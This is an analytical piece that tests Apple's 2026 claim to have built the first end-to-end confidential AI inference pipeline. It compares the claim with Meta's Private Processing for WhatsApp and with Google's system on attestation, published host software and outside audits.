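Apple has claimed to be first more than once. In 2024 it called Private Cloud Compute (PCC) the "most advanced security architecture ever deployed" for cloud AI at scale, which was easy to defend at the time because no other company had announced a comparable system.

In June 2026, Apple made the more specific claim that the wider industry had built separate components for confidential inference, but nobody had until that day combined them into a "comprehensive, end-to-end confidential inference pipeline capable of operating at global scale".

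Meta's Private Processing is the obvious counterexample. By then it had been summarising WhatsApp messages for nearly a year, and it already combined attested processors and GPUs with an independent relay and an outside log. It may have handled modest traffic, since Meta had introduced the features gradually and made them optional. But Apple's wording requires only that a pipeline be capable of global scale, and a system built for WhatsApp surely aimed at that. Google could argue the same about capacity, though its case for being "comprehensive" is weaker because outsiders can check so little of its system.

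No rival has announced rules that match Apple's on open host software and two independent roots of trust. Meta treats the software that manages its physical servers as a possible source of attacks and monitors it, but does not publish it for researchers in the way Apple promises to. Meta also leaves the links between its GPUs unencrypted and keeps its system prompts private.

Apple was also still phasing in its protections when it made the claim, and outsiders still could not test them in early December. Meta could fairly reply that it had put a working system into a popular app, on chips that other companies can buy, and had let two consultancies publish the flaws they found.

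Apple could answer that Meta's system adopted ideas Apple had published first, including non-targetability. The evidence supports a narrower version of each company's claim. In 2024 Apple became the first to run such a system at scale, using its own hardware, and in 2025 Meta became the first large company to do so with commercially available chips. If the software matches its description, Apple's extension would be the first to apply the same rules to another company's data centres.
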